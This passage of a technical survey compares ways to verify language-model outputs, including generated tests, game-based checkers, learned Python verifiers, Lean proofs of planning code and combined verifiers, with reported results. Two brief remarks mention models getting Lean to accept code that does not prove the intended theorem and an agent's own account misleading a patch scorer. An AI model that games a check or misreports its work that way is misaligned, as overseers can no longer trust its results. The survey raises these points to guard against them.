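2. A search program uses both functions on a few example problems and checks whether it really reached a goal. It reports an error if a function takes more than a second, if the successor function alters the state it received, or if a new state breaks a simple rule of the game. Each move combines two numbers into one, so the new list must be exactly one number shorter.
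3. The successor function must return moves that are known to be legal. From [6, 6, 6, 6], it must return [1, 6, 6], [0, 6, 6], [6, 6, 12] and [6, 6, 36].

The second group checks for illegal moves that the function allows, and the third for legal moves that it misses. The length rule catches a common fault, in which some models' code combined two numbers and then kept only the numbers that differed from both. Adding 1 and 4 in [1, 1, 4, 6] gives [6, 5], because the code also drops the second 1. This makes the list two numbers shorter instead of one.

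The table gives average accuracy over up to five runs with the largest and smallest OpenAI models tested. Accuracy is the share of problems that an ordinary search program solved with the generated code. In Blocksworld and Sokoban, the solution also had to be as short as possible. PrOntoQA consists of true-or-false questions that require chaining logical rules.

| Task | GPT-4o, first draft | After all tests | Model calls | GPT-4o-mini, first draft | After all tests | Model calls |
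|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 Game | 70% | 100% | 3.4 | 26% | 100% | 8.8 |
| Blocksworld | 100% | 100% | 2.0 | 0% | 83% | 10.0 |
| Small crosswords | 40% | 100% | 5.8 | 40% | 100% | 9.6 |
| Sokoban | 76% | 93% | 2.2 | 0% | 97% | 6.4 |
| PrOntoQA | 100% | 100% | 2.6 | 49% | 100% | 4.8 |

The minimum is two calls, one for each function. With feedback from a person, GPT-4 needed between 2.2 and 3.8 calls on the four tasks shared by the two studies, so with a good model, feedback from tests took only slightly more calls. The accuracy after all tests is somewhat inflated because it excludes runs that never passed them. The 83% for GPT-4o-mini on Blocksworld probably comes from a single run. These models were current when Cao and colleagues first posted the work in August 2024, and newer ones would presumably need fewer corrections.

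### Faults that pass the tests

The simple rules in the second group of tests can be surprisingly effective. In Blocksworld, every stack has one clear block at the top and one block on the table at the bottom, so the number of clear blocks must equal the number of blocks on the table. This rule catches the faulty function from the previous section that pulled A out from under C. Before the move, B and C are clear and A and B are on the table. After it, B and C are clear but only B is on the table. The rule also catches GPT-4's mistake of not recording that a newly stacked block is clear.

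It misses another fault, though. GPT-4o-mini and both Llama models wrote code that let the gripper unstack a block while it was already holding one. The new block replaced the held one, which vanished from the state. A held block is neither clear nor on the table, so losing it leaves the two counts equal. With further feedback, the models often fixed this fault, but on problems where it remained, the search could return illegal plans.

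In Sokoban, the player and the boxes must all be in different places. When Cao and colleagues left this rule out, Llama-3.1-70B wrote code that checked for walls but not for other boxes, so the player could push one box onto another. The code passed all the remaining tests but solved none of the problems correctly. With the rule included, the best run solved 82%.

The listed goal tests for the 24 Game would also miss the rounding bug that human reviewers had overlooked. None of them includes a number like 23.99999999999999, so a function that accepts only exactly 24 passes them all.

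Functions that are highly accurate in a search may still make a poor verifier. A search needs to find only one shortest plan, so code that forbids some legal moves can score 100% but reject longer correct plans from another source.

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that passing the tests doesn't guarantee soundness or completeness, and checked every solution separately, using VAL for Blocksworld and Sokoban. Their method still needs a person to choose the format of a state, supply example states with known results and think of the simple rules. This takes knowledge of the task but little programming skill. A model could write the tests instead, but the same misreading of the task might then affect both the tests and the code.

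### Learning the rules from a game

An environment that reacts to moves can replace hand-written tests. Lou and colleagues used TextArena, a collection of text games that includes chess, Sudoku and Blackjack. They were responding to language models' tendency to make illegal moves, which caused 78% of Gemini-2.5-Flash's losses in a chess competition.

AutoHarness has Gemini-2.5-Flash write two functions for each game. One checks whether a given move is legal on the current board, and the other proposes a move for that board. To test them, the system plays ten copies of the game at once for up to 1,000 steps, using the moves the code proposes. Play stops when the code crashes or makes an illegal move. The system then sends up to five of the failed steps, with their error messages, back to the model for a revision.

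The correction depends on what the legality function decided about the illegal move:

- If it approved the move, both functions are wrong and the model revises both.
- If it rejected the move, it was right, so the model revises only the function that proposes moves.

A revision can make the code worse, so the system keeps all versions in a tree, each branching from the version it revises. It chooses which version to revise next by Thompson sampling. For each version, it draws a random value from a probability distribution that reflects how promising that version looks, based on its share of legal moves, and it picks the version with the highest value. It usually picks good versions but occasionally picks weaker ones, in case their approach turns out to be easier to fix.

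Training ends when every move is legal or time runs out. It took 14.5 rounds on average across the 32 games that Lou and colleagues later used for full matches, and fewer than ten for 19 of them. Chess took 64 and Othello 62. They then tested the code for all 145 games in new runs with ten random seeds, and every move was legal. The 145 include many variants of the same game, such as 13 versions of Pig Dice and nine of the number puzzle 2048, so there are fewer than 145 distinct games.

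This training score rewards soundness much more than completeness. It counts only the moves that the code makes, and the correction rule covers only illegal moves. A chess checker that always rejected castling could therefore score 100%, since a player never has to castle.

### Why the checkers let illegal moves through in real play

In the matches, the language model proposes each move and the generated function checks it. If the function rejects the move, the model receives a warning and tries again. Lou and colleagues report the share of legal moves for 16 one-player games, and this share was below 100% in seven of them. The table shows the share for these seven games with and without the checker, as well as the average reward, which measures how well the model played.

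| Game | Legal moves, model alone | Legal moves, with checker | Reward, model alone | Reward, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifteen Puzzle | 84.7% | 96.6% | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Rush Hour | 82.2% | 97.2% | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Peg Jump | 68.0% | 98.3% | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Sokoban | 91.9% | 98.5% | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Lights Out | 100% | 99.8% | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Bandit | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 2048 | 96.6% | 99.9% | 0.22 | 0.31 |

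According to the paper's abstract, the code prevents all illegal moves in the 145 games, but these results contradict that. The paper doesn't explain the difference. One possible cause is that generated code proposes the moves in the test runs, while the language model proposes them in the matches. The model can make mistakes that the code never would, and a checker that was never tested on such mistakes may accept them. The system might also limit the number of retries and submit an illegal move when they run out.

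The difference is far too large to be chance. If moves were independent, ten runs of 1,000 moves without an error would suggest that fewer than about 0.03% of moves are illegal. In the Fifteen Puzzle, 3.4% of moves in real play were illegal, more than 100 times that rate. A developer should therefore test a generated checker on candidates from the generator it will be used with.

### Legal moves can still be bad moves

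The checkers improved play. Gemini-2.5-Flash with a checker played 40 matches against the larger Gemini-2.5-Pro in each of 16 two-player games, though both models are now well out of date. Flash won more matches than Pro in nine of the games, and it won 56.3% of all matches, compared with 38.2% for Pro. In the one-player games, Flash's average reward was 0.745 with a checker and 0.673 without one, compared with 0.707 for Pro.

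But these gains come only from avoiding illegal moves, and some games have few to avoid. In Secretary, a game about when to stop looking through a series of offers, every system tested made only legal moves, yet rewards ranged from 0.55 to 0.80. In Bandit, the reward was lower with the checker than without it. Legality hardly changed, so it can't explain the difference, which may be chance because each game had only 20 matches. In the Fifteen Puzzle, the checker removed most illegal moves, but the model still played badly.

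To improve the quality of the moves, Lou and colleagues changed the training score. In another version, code chooses every move without calling a language model. An illegal move gives this code a score of zero. Otherwise the score is

0.5 + 0.5 × reward,

so a version that makes only legal moves gets at least half the maximum, and better play earns the rest. This took 89 rounds of revision on average, about six times as many as learning the rules. The code's average reward on the one-player games was 0.870, slightly above the 0.844 of GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting. All its moves in the 16 games were legal, which fits the explanation that the checkers failed on moves from an unfamiliar source.

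### Fitting checks to labelled answers

Many tasks have no obvious tests and no environment that rejects bad steps, but a developer may have outputs labeled right or wrong. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) searches for a small set of short Python functions that together reproduce such labels. In the simplest case, the set accepts an output only if every function does.

A language model first writes up to three sets of functions. The system scores each one, picks the most promising, and makes two further calls to the model. In the first call, the model acts as a critic. It sees the code with ten wrong outputs that the set accepted and ten right ones that it rejected, or fewer if there are fewer errors. It then describes the loopholes, the checks that are too strict and the checks that are missing. In the second call, the model acts as a modifier and uses this criticism to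 write up to three revised sets. The system repeats this 20 times. The score that decides which set to revise is

F1 + α × √(log(1 + T) / (1 + t)) − β × (number of functions) + γ × (feasibility).

F1 measures how well the set's verdicts match the labels. T is the number of revisions so far and t is the number of times the system has revised this particular set, so the second term favours sets that it has revised less often. The third term favours small sets. Feasibility is 1 if the set correctly judges more than half of the right outputs and more than half of the wrong ones, and 0 otherwise. The weights α, β and γ are each 0.1, 0.5 or 1. Even with β at 0.1, an extra function must raise F1 by ten percentage points to make up for the larger set during the search. The system makes its final choice by F1 and uses size only to break ties.

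Pezeshkpour and Hruschka tested the method on GPT-4.1's outputs for AIME (mathematics), LiveCodeBench (programming), ComplexFuncBench (chains of calls to software tools) and IFBench (following instructions about form, such as a word limit). The table shows F1 for the first draft and the final set of functions written by each model. The last row is calculated from GPT-4.1's accuracy on each benchmark.

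| Model writing the checks | AIME | LiveCodeBench | ComplexFuncBench | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 38.8 to 80.1 | 47.4 to 79.6 | 30.1 to 85.1 | 28.5 to 42.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 56.6 to 73.8 | 43.7 to 56.8 | 27.7 to 62.4 | 25.7 to 39.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.7 to 62.5 | 38.6 to 64.0 | 55.6 to 96.4 | 29.4 to 81.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 38.8 to 51.5 | 37.8 to 49.9 | 47.9 to 84.9 | 41.1 to 51.7 |
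| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.8 to 73.1 | 37.8 to 37.8 | 27.7 to 54.0 | 39.5 to 59.1 |
| Rejecting every output | 38.8 | 37.9 | 27.7 | 39.5 |

The last row assumes that F1 is the average of two scores, one for identifying correct outputs and one for identifying incorrect ones. The published figures fit this assumption closely. Eight of the 20 first drafts score within 0.1 points of a verifier that rejects everything, so they were probably useless. The largest improvement, 55 points, started from a draft that was only slightly better than a verifier that rejects everything.

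This comparison also changes the interpretation of two other results. Claude Haiku 4.5 made no progress on LiveCodeBench, and its checks probably rejected every output both before and after the search. For GPT-5.4 mini on IFBench, the search probably replaced one useless set of checks with another, since the 13.8-point gain equals the difference between the scores of a verifier that accepts every output (25.7) and one that rejects every output (39.5).

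### What the learned checks examine

A mathematics problem has no environment to check a solution against, so it is not obvious what a short Python function could verify in an AIME solution. The best set of verifiers, written by GPT-5.4, has three functions. The first requires the final answer to match a field called "reference_answer". The second rejects solutions that state more than one final answer. The third rejects solutions that look unfinished or stuck, for example because the word "try" appears at least 12 times. Without the reference answer, the set checks only for signs that the model was confused, so a confident wrong solution would pass.

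It is unclear what the reference field contained. Before the functions run, a language model reads the problem and the solution and fills in the fields they need. It is told to leave a field empty if it can't find the value. If the reference field were always empty, the first function would reject every solution, and the set would score 38.8 instead of 80.1. So the field must often have contained either the recorded answer or one the model supplied. The set would not work on new problems if it relied on the recorded answer, and if the model supplied the answer, then the model did the real checking and the Python code only compared two numbers.

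The approach suits IFBench better, because its requirements are in the request. The best set, written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, looks for phrases such as "between 50 and 80 words" and then counts the words. But many of its patterns copy the benchmark's exact wording, such as an instruction to make "stairs" by indenting each line further. The same instruction in different words would match none of them.

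Pezeshkpour and Hruschka did not hold out any tasks, so the scores in the table come from the same labelled outputs that guided the search. They also tried 27 combinations of the three weights and reported the best for each model and benchmark. With 20 revisions of up to three sets each, that allows about 1,600 candidate sets. Only 60 AIME solutions were used to judge them, so some sets would match the labels well by luck.

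A second test ran the same checks on outputs from another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Many sets of checks still did well, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's IFBench checks scored 79.5. On ComplexFuncBench, however, the final sets by GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored no better than their first drafts, and GPT-5.4 mini's fell from 49.7 to 46.1. Some checks therefore work for a new generator, but the test reused the same problems, so it doesn't measure whether they work on new tasks.

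When GPT-4.1 could run the checks on a draft before answering, its accuracy rose from 34.7% to 51.7% on IFBench, from 61.7% to 63.3% on ComplexFuncBench, and from 36.7% to 43.3% on AIME, a gain of four problems out of 60. These were again the problems used in the search, so the gains on new problems may be smaller.

### Proofs about generated planning code

Tests, games and labels cover a limited number of cases, while a mathematical proof can cover every case. In autumn 2026, two groups had GPT-5.6 Sol write planning code in Lean and proofs about that code. In both projects, the model uses Lean's error messages to revise a proof until the kernel accepts it. The code finds plans instead of checking them, but the same method could be used to correct a checker.

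In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026) had the model write one program per planning domain that solves every problem in that domain. One domain is Spanner, in which a worker walks along a one-way path to a gate, picks up spanners on the way and tightens loose nuts at the gate. Each spanner works only once. The program picks up every spanner and uses a different one for each nut. The theorem is that for every valid problem, each action in the program's plan is possible and the plan reaches the goal.

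People defined what counts as a valid problem. In Spanner, a valid problem must have at least as many spanners as nuts and a path without loops. Without the first requirement the theorem would be false, because no program can tighten three nuts with two spanners. People also supplied facts that stay true throughout a plan, such as that each nut is either tight or loose. The strategies came from earlier work, with revisions where necessary, so the model only had to program and prove them.

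The model completed the proof in 12 of the 13 domains, taking between 9 and 54 minutes for each. In seven domains it wrote the whole proof at once and needed two to four attempts. In the other six it replied that the proof was too complex. Stein and colleagues then had it outline smaller lemmas and prove them one by one, which worked in five of the six after 11 to 45 exchanges. The exception was Transport, where the program solved every easy and medium test problem but the model couldn't prove that it always would. The success of splitting the proof into lemmas fits the observation in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) that a verifier's feedback helps most in a form the model can act on, such as a counterexample or a smaller subgoal.

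Models sometimes get Lean to accept code that doesn't prove the intended theorem, so the team checked the theorem's wording, the axioms and the finished file.

In *LeanPlan*, Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) proved a different property, admissibility, which guarantees that the first plan their search returns is a shortest one. The search program, A*, uses a heuristic, a function h that estimates how many actions remain before the goal. It first explores the states where the number of actions so far plus the estimate is lowest. The heuristic is admissible if it never overestimates the number of actions remaining.

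Testing admissibility directly is difficult because it requires knowing the shortest plan from every state. The model instead proves two simpler facts, that h is zero at every goal and that no single action lowers h by more than 1. If a plan of n actions leads from state s to a goal, h falls from h(s) to zero in n steps of at most 1 each, so h(s) can't be greater than n.

In one domain, a lift carries passengers between floors. The model's heuristic is

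h = 2W + R + F,

where W is the number of passengers waiting, R is the number aboard, and F is the number of other floors the lift still has to visit. Suppose the lift is on floor 1 and one passenger wants to go from floor 2 to floor 5. Then W is 1, R is 0 and F is 2, so h is 4. The shortest plan does have four actions: move to floor 2, let the passenger board, move to floor 5, and let the passenger leave.

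A provably admissible heuristic can still be useless. One that always returns zero, for example, gives the search no guidance. Pereira and colleagues therefore also compared each heuristic with Scorpion, a leading conventional planner, on training problems. They accepted a heuristic only if it solved at least as many problems as Scorpion and explored fewer states on the problems that both solved. For each of the 13 domains, the model produced a heuristic that met both requirements, at an average of 70 minutes and $17.30 per domain. On new problems, the planner using these heuristics solved 348 of 1,170 within five minutes each, while Scorpion solved 272.

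The model could choose which assumptions its proof relied on, as long as they held for every training problem. The planner checks these assumptions before each search and rejects any problem that breaks one, as three of the 1,170 test problems did. The checks also exposed a mistake in the competition's training data, where one problem described a floor tile as both clear and occupied by a robot.

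In both projects, an ordinary program translated the planning rules from PDDL into Lean, which avoids the errors that models make in such translations. *Towards Automated Formal Verification of zkEVMs Using LLM-Guided Constraint Synthesis* (2026) instead describes a system in which a model translates the source code of zkEVMs, which produce cryptographic proofs that blockchain transactions ran correctly, into input for the logic solver Z3. The model uses error messages and counterexamples to repair its translation. But according to the paper, a small slip, such as a missing condition, can leave a translation that runs but is unsound.

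### What each signal has to know already

Each of these methods replaces the reviewer with another source of truth, which someone must have built beforehand.

| Signal | What must already exist | What a passing result covers |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Correct results for a few inputs, and rules that every state obeys | The tested inputs |
| Environment | A program that enforces the rules | The moves tried so far |
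| Labelled outputs | Tasks with known answers | The labelled outputs |
| Formal proof | Formal rules and a definition of a valid task | Every valid task, but only the property proved |

AutoHarness needs a lot from the environment relative to what it gives the developer. TextArena already contains code that decides whether a move is legal, and AutoHarness produces an imperfect copy of it. A system that can try moves in the environment without penalty doesn't need the copy. The copy is useful when an illegal move has serious consequences, such as losing a chess game or damaging a robot, and a simulator is available during training but not during deployment.

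Unit tests need much less. The Blocksworld tests for missing legal moves used two example states and the moves along two plans. But unit tests depend heavily on what their author thinks to check, as the Sokoban result shows. An environment enforces even the rules that nobody remembered to write down, although a rule shows up only when the code breaks it.

Labels contain the least information per example. A failed test shows the state and the wrong result, and a game can report that a particular move was illegal, but a label shows only that an output was wrong. The model has to infer the reason, and many explanations will fit a few dozen labels. Still, labels are the only one of these signals available when nobody can write down the rules. A developer who uses them should keep some tasks out of the search and test the final checks on those.

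A proof covers the most cases and needs the most precise description of the task. It adds little to checking individual plans, because anyone with a full set of formal rules can already run VAL. It is worth the effort for properties that a validator can't check from one plan, such as whether a shorter plan exists or whether a program will also solve the next problem.

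## Do combined verifiers do better than one?

A developer with two imperfect verifiers can require both to accept a candidate. Suppose a generator solves a task 5% of the time, and each verifier accepts 90% of correct candidates and 10% of wrong ones. By the success formula, either verifier alone has a precision ceiling of 32%. If their errors are independent, together they accept 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of correct candidates and 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of wrong ones, and the ceiling rises to 81%. If they make exactly the same errors, requiring both gives the same result as using one.

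The table adds a case in between, where the two verdicts have a correlation of 0.2 among correct candidates and among wrong ones.

| Verifiers | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | Ceiling | Average draws until one passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90% | 10% | 32% | 7 |
| Two, independent errors | 81% | 1% | 81% | 20 |
| Two, correlation of 0.2 | 83% | 2.8% | 61% | 15 |
| Two, identical errors | 90% | 10% | 32% | 7 |

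Even this weak correlation lowers the ceiling by 20 points. A second verifier raises the ceiling exactly when, among the candidates the first has accepted, it accepts a larger share of the correct ones than of the wrong ones. A verifier that is accurate on average still fails this test if it accepts the same wrong candidates that are nearly correct as the first does.

This suggests pairing verifiers from different sources, because more opinions and tests from the same model often repeat its first mistake, as the results on correlated judges showed. *Verification Trap* (2026) gives another example from programming tasks with a false premise. It used a model's tests to select one of 64 programs, and measured how often the selected program was wrong when a correct one was available. Increasing the number of tests from 5 to 30 did not change this rate on HumanEval+ and lowered it by only 2.6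 points on MBPP.

### Tests and a trained scorer

In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) combined verifiers from two sources to choose among software repairs. Their repair agent, a 32-billion-parameter model, wrote 26 patches for each issue in SWE-bench Verified. The first verifier ran tests that a second agent wrote to reproduce the reported bug, along with the project's existing regression tests, which showed whether a patch had broken anything else. The second verifier, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on successful and failed repairs, read each patch and the full record of the repair agent's reasoning, commands and results.

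| How the system chose a patch | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| Single attempt, no choice | 34.4% |
| Trained scorer | 42.8% |
| Tests | 43.7% |
| Scorer and existing regression tests | 47.4% |
| Scorer and all tests | 51.0% |
| Perfect choice | 64.4% |

The tests and the scorer each achieved about 30% of the possible gain alone, and together they achieved 55%. More than half of the gain from adding the tests to the scorer came from regression tests that people had already written.

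The two verifiers fail in different ways. On most issues, fewer than 20% of the generated tests distinguished the top-ranked correct patches from the top-ranked wrong ones, so many patches tied. On a few issues, up to 10% of the tests passed wrong patches and failed correct ones. The scorer rarely produces ties, but the agent's own account of its work can mislead it. When it approved one wrong patch, it gave most attention to passages where the agent said the fix worked. The account is still useful, because a scorer given only the patches solved just 37.6% of issues.

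To combine the verifiers, the system keeps the patches with the highest scores, and of these, only the ones that pass the most regression tests. It ranks the remaining patches by the number of generated tests they pass plus their score. Because the score lies between 0 and 1, it only breaks ties. Without the initial filter by score, the result falls to 49.8%, probably because misleading tests can then push poor patches up the ranking.

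Extra tests can also be a better use of compute than extra patches. Increasing the number of patches from 16 to 21 raised the success rate from 47.6% to 48.4%, while running the test-writing agent five more times instead raised it to 49.3%.

*SWE-RM* (2025) notes that DeepSWE, another software agent project, also gained from combining tests with a learned scorer. But replacing a weak verifier can help as much as adding a second one. *SWE-World* (2026) trained a scorer that predicts a test report before it judges a patch. With eight candidates, this scorer raised the success rate from 55.0% to 68.2%, while the *R2E-Gym* scorer reached 59.4% on the same candidates.

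### Do different methods make different mistakes?

Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, measured the overlap directly. Their system rewrites a solution as a series of states. Each step must be justified by a citation, a computation or a fact from the problem, and a language model judges whether the justification accounts for everything that changed, so a hidden assumption appears as an unexplained change.

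The baselines for this method were two judges, Claude Opus and a GPT-based model called Codex, which read each solution as a whole and gave it a confidence score. The test used 185 expert-level questions from a checked version of Humanity's Last Exam, and each method accepted 105 answers.

| Accepted by | Answers accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Theoria | 105 | 91.4% |
| Opus | 105 | 92.4% |
| Codex | 105 | 93.3% |
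| Theoria and Opus | 77 | 96.1% |
| Theoria and Codex | 86 | 95.3% |
| At least two of the three | 109 | 93.6% |
| All three | 67 | 97.0% |

Requiring agreement made the accepted answers more reliable but left fewer of them. Restricting a single judge to its 77 most confident answers would probably produce some of the same gain in reliability.

The evidence that different methods make different mistakes is mixed. Theoria and Opus each accepted eight of the solver's 30 wrong answers, and two of those were the same, which is about the overlap expected by chance. But Theoria and Codex had four wrong acceptances in common, as many as Opus and Codex did. In this small sample, using a different method did not consistently reduce shared mistakes more than using a different model with the same method.

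Combining two verifiers can also add little even when their results differ. In a second test, GPT-5.5 looked for a planted error in each of 95 proofs. It caught 90 errors when it checked step by step and 79 when it judged the whole proof, with most of the difference in hidden assumptions. Judging the whole proof caught only one error that the step-by-step check missed, so requiring proofs to pass both checks would have caught 91.

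### Running code before scoring

*T1* (Kang, Jeong and Cho, 2025) added a second check to make up for very small scorers' known weakness in arithmetic. A model with 1 billion parameters became much less accurate at checking sums as the number of sums grew, but letting it write and run code removed most of the decline.

In T1, a small model turns each candidate solution into a Python program and runs it. The filter value f is 1 if the result supports the solution's answer and 0 if it doesn't. A learned scorer gives the solution a score r, and the final score is f × r, so a solution that fails the filter gets a final score of 0 however high r is.

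With 64 solutions per MATH-500 problem, a 1-billion-parameter scorer with this filter did better than an 8-billion-parameter scorer without it. Writing the code added only 14% to the tokens used for verification. The filter helped most with algebra, number theory and counting, but lowered accuracy on geometry and on the hardest problems. It also can't recover a correct solution it has rejected.

Running the code makes the arithmetic exact, but the filter isn't sound. The model writes the program from the solution's reasoning, so the program can repeat a misreading of the problem.

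Other systems let the verifier choose its tool. *VerifiAgent* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2025) first checks whether a solution is complete and consistent. It then picks a Python interpreter, a symbolic solver or a search engine, uses it to work out an answer, and compares that answer with the solution's. With GPT-4o as the agent, its verdicts on MATH solutions were right 85% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-4o with a plain prompt. The improvement was only one or two points on two sets of logic problems.

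The agent can also decide when to stop sampling. GPT-4o's accuracy on MATH rose from 69.4% to 74.0% with an average of 1.5 solutions per problem, slightly above the 73.5% from majority voting over ten solutions. But the tools didn't make up for a weak verifier. When GPT-4o checked solutions by the stronger o3-mini, accuracy rose only from 87.9% to 88.3%, while majority voting reached 91.1%.

### Weighting many weak verifiers

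With dozens of verifiers, requiring all of them to accept an answer would reject nearly every answer, and a plain average weights bad verifiers the same as good ones. Labelled answers would show which verifiers to trust, but they are expensive. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) introduced Weaver, which estimates each verifier's accuracy mainly from how often it agrees with the others.

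Weaver first turns every score into an accept or reject verdict and drops the least informative verifiers. For verifiers i and j with independent errors, two equations hold:

share that i accepts = tᵢp + fᵢ(1 − p)

share that both accept = tᵢtⱼp + fᵢfⱼ(1 − p)

Here t and f are the true- and false-acceptance rates, and p is the share of answers that are correct. Weaver can calculate the left-hand sides without labels, and it estimates p from labels for about 1% of the questions. Three verifiers give six equations for six unknown rates. More verifiers give more equations than unknowns, and Weaver finds the rates that fit them best. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each answer is correct, given all the verdicts, and submits the answer most likely to be correct.

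Combining the two equations shows why agreement reveals accuracy. Let cᵢⱼ be the amount by which the share that both accept exceeds what unrelated verdicts would give. Then

cᵢⱼ = p(1 − p)(tᵢ − fᵢ)(tⱼ − fⱼ).

Suppose p is 0.5 and the three pairs have c₁₂ = 0.12, c₁₃ = 0.04 and c₂₃ = 0.03. For the first verifier, (t₁ − f₁)² = (0.12 × 0.04)/(0.03 × 0.25) = 0.64, so t₁ − f₁ is 0.8. The same calculation gives 0.6 for the second verifier and 0.2 for the third, so the third should get little weight. Taking the positive square roots assumes that most of the verifiers are better than chance.

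The method fails when verifiers share mistakes. If two verifiers accept the same wrong answers, they will often agree, and the equations treat that agreement as a sign of accuracy.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues used Weaver to combine 33 reward models and language-model judges and choose among 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B. Across four benchmarks it chose correctly 87.7% of the time, compared with 72.2% for majority voting and 69.1% for a plain average of ten highly ranked reward models. That average is a weak baseline, though. In *FUSE*, Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026) averaged the whole pool of verifiers and got much closer to Weaver's accuracy, as the first three rows of the table show. The best single verifier is the one the answer key shows to be most accurate.

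| Questions | Random answer | Best single verifier | Plain average | Weaver | FUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 78.0% | 87.2% | 92.4% | 93.4% | 92.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.3% | 50.8% | 57.6% | 64.1% | 64.4% |
| MMLU Pro | 69.9% | 85.6% | 87.0% | 90.2% | 91.4% |
| IMO Shortlist | 53.3% | 59.7% | 63.8% | 62.1% | 63.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 52.1% | 53.5% | 51.4% | 51.2% | 54.3% |

The last two rows use newer generators and seven to nine verifiers. On the IMO Shortlist olympiad problems, the verifiers were about equally accurate and their errors were almost independent, so a plain average did as well as any weighting. On Humanity's Last Exam, both the plain average and Weaver did worse than picking an answer at random.

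FUSE needs no labels and tries to limit the effect of mistakes that verifiers share. It adjusts each verifier's acceptance threshold to make the verdicts look as independent as possible, then estimates the verifiers' accuracy. On Humanity's Last Exam, it scored 2.2 points higher than picking an answer at random, even though the test left out questions where none of the candidate answers was correct.

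Weaver did worse than one verifier in other cases too. On MATH-500, with answers from the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, Lee and colleagues measured 74.8% for Weaver and 82.8% for the best single verifier. Iyengar used Weaver's published scores to choose answers on GPQA and got about 43% right, while a single call to a randomly chosen judge got 46% to 49%. The 43% conflicts with the 66% that Lee and colleagues report for Weaver on GPQA, and the reason is unclear. A developer should therefore compare any combination with its best single verifier on a few labelled tasks.

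### What the extra verifiers cost

Running all of Weaver's verifiers on 100 answers to a question takes about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations. Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a 400-million-parameter model to imitate the combined score, which kept about 98% of the accuracy and cut verification compute by 99.97%. This model is again a single trained scorer, and Lee and colleagues point out that such a fixed model may do worse on unfamiliar questions.

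For software agents, checking patches can use more tokens than writing them. In *LatentSift*, Han, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined a procedure like the one in *R2E-Gym*. Writing 16 patches per issue took about 850,000 tokens, and verifying them took about 1,050,000, mostly because the scorer reread the full record of every attempt. LatentSift first filters out half the patches without rereading these records, by comparing the generator's internal states with stored states from earlier successes and failures. The tests and the scorer then check the remaining patches. This used 62% fewer verification tokens and solved 60.1% of issues instead of 59.3%.

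The first cut is easy, since keeping a random half of the patches would still leave a correct one for 93% of the issues that had one, compared with 97% for the scorer and 98% for LatentSift. But LatentSift needs access to the generator's internal states.

Extra requirements also reject more correct candidates. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) used specialised prompts to help small models find errors in proofs, but some of them rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs. Only about a quarter of correct proofs would pass three independent checks that strict. The paper therefore ran a second search for a combination of prompts that still found errors but rejected fewer correct proofs.

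### Keeping a sound check as a requirement

If one verifier is sound, the system should require its approval, as the LLM-Modulo framework does with its hard critics. Other verifiers can then rank or reject candidates that pass, without weakening the guarantee.

Averaging the sound check with other scores loses the guarantee. Suppose a system averages a proof checker's verdict, 0 or 1, with scores from nine learned verifiers. A wrong proof gets 0 from the checker and 0.9 from each of the others, for an average of 0.81. A correct proof gets 1 from the checker and 0.7 from the others, for an average of 0.73, so the system submits the wrong proof. Giving the checker more weight would fix this case, but if every proof were wrong, the system would still submit the one with the highest average, whereas a system that required the checker's approval would submit nothing.

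Generated tests don't justify the same treatment, because some of them are wrong. Counting the passes, as Jain and colleagues do, is safer.

The order of the checks affects how much computation they take. A fast sound check such as VAL should run first, so that the language model runs only on valid plans. When the sound check is slow, a fast learned filter can go first. The filter may reject some correct candidates, but the sound check will reject any wrong ones it lets through.
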